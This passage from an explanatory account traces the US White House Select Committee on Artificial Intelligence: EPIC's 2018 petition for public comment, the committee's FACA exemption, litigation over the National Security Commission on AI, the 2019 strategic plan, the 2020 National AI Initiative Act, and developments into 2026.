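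Quartz itself noted that no country except China had a technology sector of similar size, which partly answers the objection. American companies were already paying for a great deal of AI research, so the federal government had less reason to copy the programs of governments without such companies. But this does not answer the objection for fields that companies neglect, and the need to fund those fields was the 2016 strategic plan's main argument for federal spending.

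A better reply is that the government never had to choose between the committee and new funding. Only Congress could appropriate money, and agencies would need to coordinate their research however much they received. This is a fair defense of the committee, but it does not excuse the administration for having no national strategy to go with it in May 2018.

### The petition of July 4, 2018

The complaint about secrecy came mainly from the civil liberties group EPIC. In June, EPIC's *White House Organizes Secret Meeting on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) objected that the committee had not invited the public to its first meeting, and that the summit had been closed as well. On July 4, EPIC and several scientific societies, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the engineering society IEEE, sent a petition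 to Kratsios at OSTP. MeriTalk counted six organizations and more than 80 individuals among the signers, while EPIC reported nearly 100 experts. The day before, ACM SIGAI's *White House OSTP Petition* (2018) had put the number of individuals at about 75 and was still inviting members to sign.

The petitioners argued that AI would affect people who had no part in making policy for it. EPIC had already sued Customs and Border Protection over secret tools that assigned risk scores to travelers. The committee would deal with subjects such as biometric identification, but its structure gave the public no part in the work. The petitioners saw the results already in OSTP's summit report, which did not contain the words "accountability," "transparency," "ethics" or "fairness" and mentioned privacy only to assure readers that researchers could use personal data without compromising it. In a statement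 to a Senate committee that August, EPIC (2018) added that the charter named only the private sector as a source of advice. It warned that without broader input, the Select Committee would "fail to understand and mitigate the risks of AI deployment".

The petitioners asked OSTP to issue a request for information, a formal notice inviting public comment. They proposed six questions:

- what harms AI might cause, and how the country currently deals with them
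- which laws apply to AI, and whether they are adequate
- how companies and agencies could be more open about their use of AI
- which technical measures could increase the benefits and reduce the risks
- what other countries have learned
- which future trends should inform the discussion

The objectors also had a precedent in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which had invited anyone to send up to 2,000 words by July 22 of that year.

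The words' absence from the report is weak evidence, because the report was short and covered an event about industry, and the 2016 strategic plan, with its strategies on ethics and safety, was still in place. Calling the June meeting "secret" is also an overstatement, since OSTP published a short account of what the members had discussed. The complaint about the committee's structure is stronger, because the charter contains no role for the public.

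The petitioners formally requested a comment process, which would not have interfered with private discussion among officials. Officials could make a good argument that the meetings themselves should stay closed because they need privacy to discuss budgets and classified programs frankly, and the charter did include research critical to national security. In August, EPIC complained that OSTP had still not announced any plan for public participation.

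### The private-sector clause and FACA

In Clause E of the charter, the National Science and Technology Council did allow the committee to "interact with and receive ad hoc advice from various private-sector groups" in ways consistent with the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The clause does not define these groups, so they might include universities and nonprofits as well as companies. It does not require the committee to listen to them.

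Congress passed FACA in 1972 to regulate the boards and commissions that advise the executive branch. Bodies under the act must generally announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their records available. The act generally applies if at least one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee, according to Marchsteiner's Congressional Research Service report, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

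The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* defines an advisory committee as any committee or similar group that the president or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice. The Select Committee fits that description, but the law excludes committees made up "wholly of full-time, or permanent part-time" federal officers or employees. Only federal officials could sit on the Select Committee, so it was almost certainly exempt.

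Without the exclusion, a regular meeting of officials from several agencies could count as an advisory committee and require public notice. The exclusion depends entirely on who the members are, so the Select Committee would have lost it by giving a seat to an executive or a professor. A standing panel of company advisers might have come under FACA separately, which probably explains the words "ad hoc" in clause E.

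Despite the exemption, EPIC used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to obtain emails between OSTP and NSF about the committee. But FOIA only lets people request documents that already exist, so it did not entitle anyone to advance notice of meetings or to attend them.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress took a different approach with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which it created later in 2018. Representative Elise Stefanik had introduced a bill for such a commission in March, before the Select Committee was founded and before Mattis wrote his letter. The commission had 15 members and reported to both the president and Congress. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and EPIC complained that large technology companies dominated its membership.

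The commission also met in private. In September 2019 EPIC requested its records and access to its meetings, and sued two weeks later. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia first ruled that the commission was an agency subject to FOIA. The government then argued in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, and that the members were permanent part-time employees, which would have placed the commission within the exclusion.

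McFadden rejected both arguments on June 1, 2020. Congress had made the members federal employees, but only for the life of a temporary commission, so they were not permanent employees. He also noted that Congress had exempted other bodies from FACA in the same law, but not this one. The commission held its first public meeting on July 20, and FedScoop reported that it had filed an advisory committee charter.

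The ruling did not threaten the Select Committee, whose members held regular government posts. It does show the tradeoff the White House made in 2018 by choosing a committee of officials, which could deliberate in private but had no members from the companies and universities that did most of the research.

### From the request for comment to the 2019 plan

On September 26, 2018, NITRD's coordination office, acting for the Select Committee, asked the public whether and how the government should revise the 2016 strategic plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) allowed anyone to send up to ten pages by October 26. The office wanted to hear from people affected by AI research as well as from researchers.

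EPIC's *White House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a page that collects its posts on the subject, described the request as following its petition. In March 2019 EPIC wrote that it had "successfully petitioned" the committee to include public input, though the same post complained that a new White House website on AI gave the public no way to comment. The request came twelve weeks after the petition, but the notice does not mention the petition and explains the request by saying that the plan should reflect current priorities. OSTP had also invited comments on AI in 2016, so officials may have intended to do so again anyway. The petition could have influenced the timing or the decision, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

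The petitioners had requested public comment on AI policy in general, including the adequacy of existing law, but NITRD asked only about a research plan. Respondents could still raise ethics and safety, which had their own strategies in the plan. Four scientific societies, AAAI, ACM, CRA and SIAM (2018), sent a joint response. ACM had also helped organize the petition.

The members discussed a summary of the responses at their second meeting, on November 30. The update from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy does not give the number of responses or describe their content. In a joint statement, the co-chairs credited American success in AI to long-term fundamental research but announced no new funding.

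On February 11, 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which established the American AI Initiative and made the Select Committee responsible for coordinating it. The White House later summarized the order as five areas of work: more research investment, access to federal data and computing, technical standards, the workforce, and work with allies. The order partly answered the critics who wanted a strategy, because the president himself had now set national goals for AI.

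The order did less to answer the complaint about money. Brookings' *Assessing Trump's artificial intelligence executive order* welcomed the aims but found it unclear how much funding would follow, and predicted that the initiative would likely "fall flat" without more money. It also doubted that agencies would coordinate, since they have reasons to pursue their own vision instead of the White House's. Its comparison of $1.1 billion in American spending with the $150 billion that China was supposedly committing over a decade is less convincing, because the $150 billion appears to be the figure the Chinese plan gave for the future size of the country's AI industry, not for government spending.

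The order also led to a second request for comment. In July 2019 the White House asked which federal data and models it should open to AI researchers. EPIC and more than two dozen experts supported releasing data that did not identify individuals and warned against using personal records.

The White House published the updated strategic plan on June 21, 2019. It kept the seven strategies of 2016 and added an eighth, on partnerships between the government, universities, companies and allies. According to HFES's *Snapshot Federal Conversations in Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter from a society of human factors specialists, the addition reflected the progress of commercial AI. The plan credits input from researchers, civil society organizations and individuals, among others, and lists fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency among the common themes. The committee's main publication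 thus included the words that the petitioners had found missing from the summit report. The petitioners' effect on the plan is hard to judge, because the 2016 version already had a strategy on ethics and the main addition concerned partnerships.

### The National AI Initiative Act of 2020

Congress gave this kind of coordination a basis in law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on January 1, 2021. The act's provisions, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code (Commerce and Trade), require an interagency committee that resembles the Select Committee but has more duties.

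| | 2018 charter | 2020 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | OSTP, NSF and DARPA | OSTP's director, with Commerce, NSF or Energy in annual rotation |
| Other members | Ten listed seats, including the chairs; co-chairs may add federal bodies | Agencies that OSTP's director and the agency head agree on |
| Strategic plan | Not required | Due within two years, with an update at least every three |
| Budget | May recommend research priorities | Must propose a coordinated annual budget to OMB |
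| Reports to Congress | Not required | Annual |
| Outside views | May receive ad hoc advice | Must take them into consideration |

The largest change in the committee's leadership was that DARPA lost its place. The Defense Department cannot hold the rotating chair, and NSF holds it only when OSTP's director selects NSF. The Commerce Department can now co-chair the committee, so NIST, its technical standards agency, may share the leadership.

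The Act partly meets the complaint about money. The interagency committee must propose a budget balanced across the whole initiative, and its annual report to fifteen congressional committees must break down spending for six departments and agencies. Congress could therefore see whether the agencies' spending matched their plan. But the committee still cannot appropriate money, and the dispute has continued. In a 2026 letter arguing against lower science budgets, Representative Valerie Foushee cited the National Security Commission's recommendation that federal AI research funding double every year and reach $32 billion by fiscal year 2026.

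Congress kept the interagency committee of officials and created a separate advisory body for outsiders. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from universities, companies and civil society, including civil rights and disability rights organizations. Among other duties, it advises on whether the initiative deals adequately with ethics, safety and legal rights. The interagency committee must consider its recommendations, and the interagency committee's own strategic plan must cover research on ethics, safety and bias. This arrangement gives outsiders a permanent way to advise the officials, though not seats on their committee, and goes well beyond what the petitioners requested in 2018.

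### The Select Committee since January 2021

In January 2021, the White House announced that the Select Committee was "being expanded and made permanent" and named it the senior interagency body under the new Act. ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021) reported that the committee would oversee a new National AI Initiative Office. The office's first director was Lynne Parker, who had co-led the task force behind the 2016 strategic plan.

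The administration called the Select Committee "permanent," but the Act does not name it. The Act requires OSTP's director to "establish or designate" an interagency committee, so a later director could give the work to a different group without a change in the law.

The committee's present status, members and co-chairs are unclear, because a search for a charter from 2025 or 2026 found only the 2018 text. Kratsios returned to the White House as OSTP's director in March 2025. His office led the AI Action Plan of July 2025, for which the White House had received more than 10,000 public comments. NSF had also asked for comments in April 2025 on a new research strategic plan, and the Action Plan recommends that OSTP lead the update.

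*Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's briefing for a January hearing with Kratsios, summarizes agencies' roles under the 2020 Act, which the House committee was considering reauthorizing. It describes OSTP as the coordinator and does not mention the Select Committee. The Select Committee may still be meeting within OSTP's process, but it was no longer prominent in the administration's account of AI policy.

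On October 4, 2026, Trump announced another White House body to coordinate AI, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. None of the four comes from OSTP, NSF or DARPA, and their task extends beyond research to the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not specified its powers. Its relationship to the Select Committee is also unclear.
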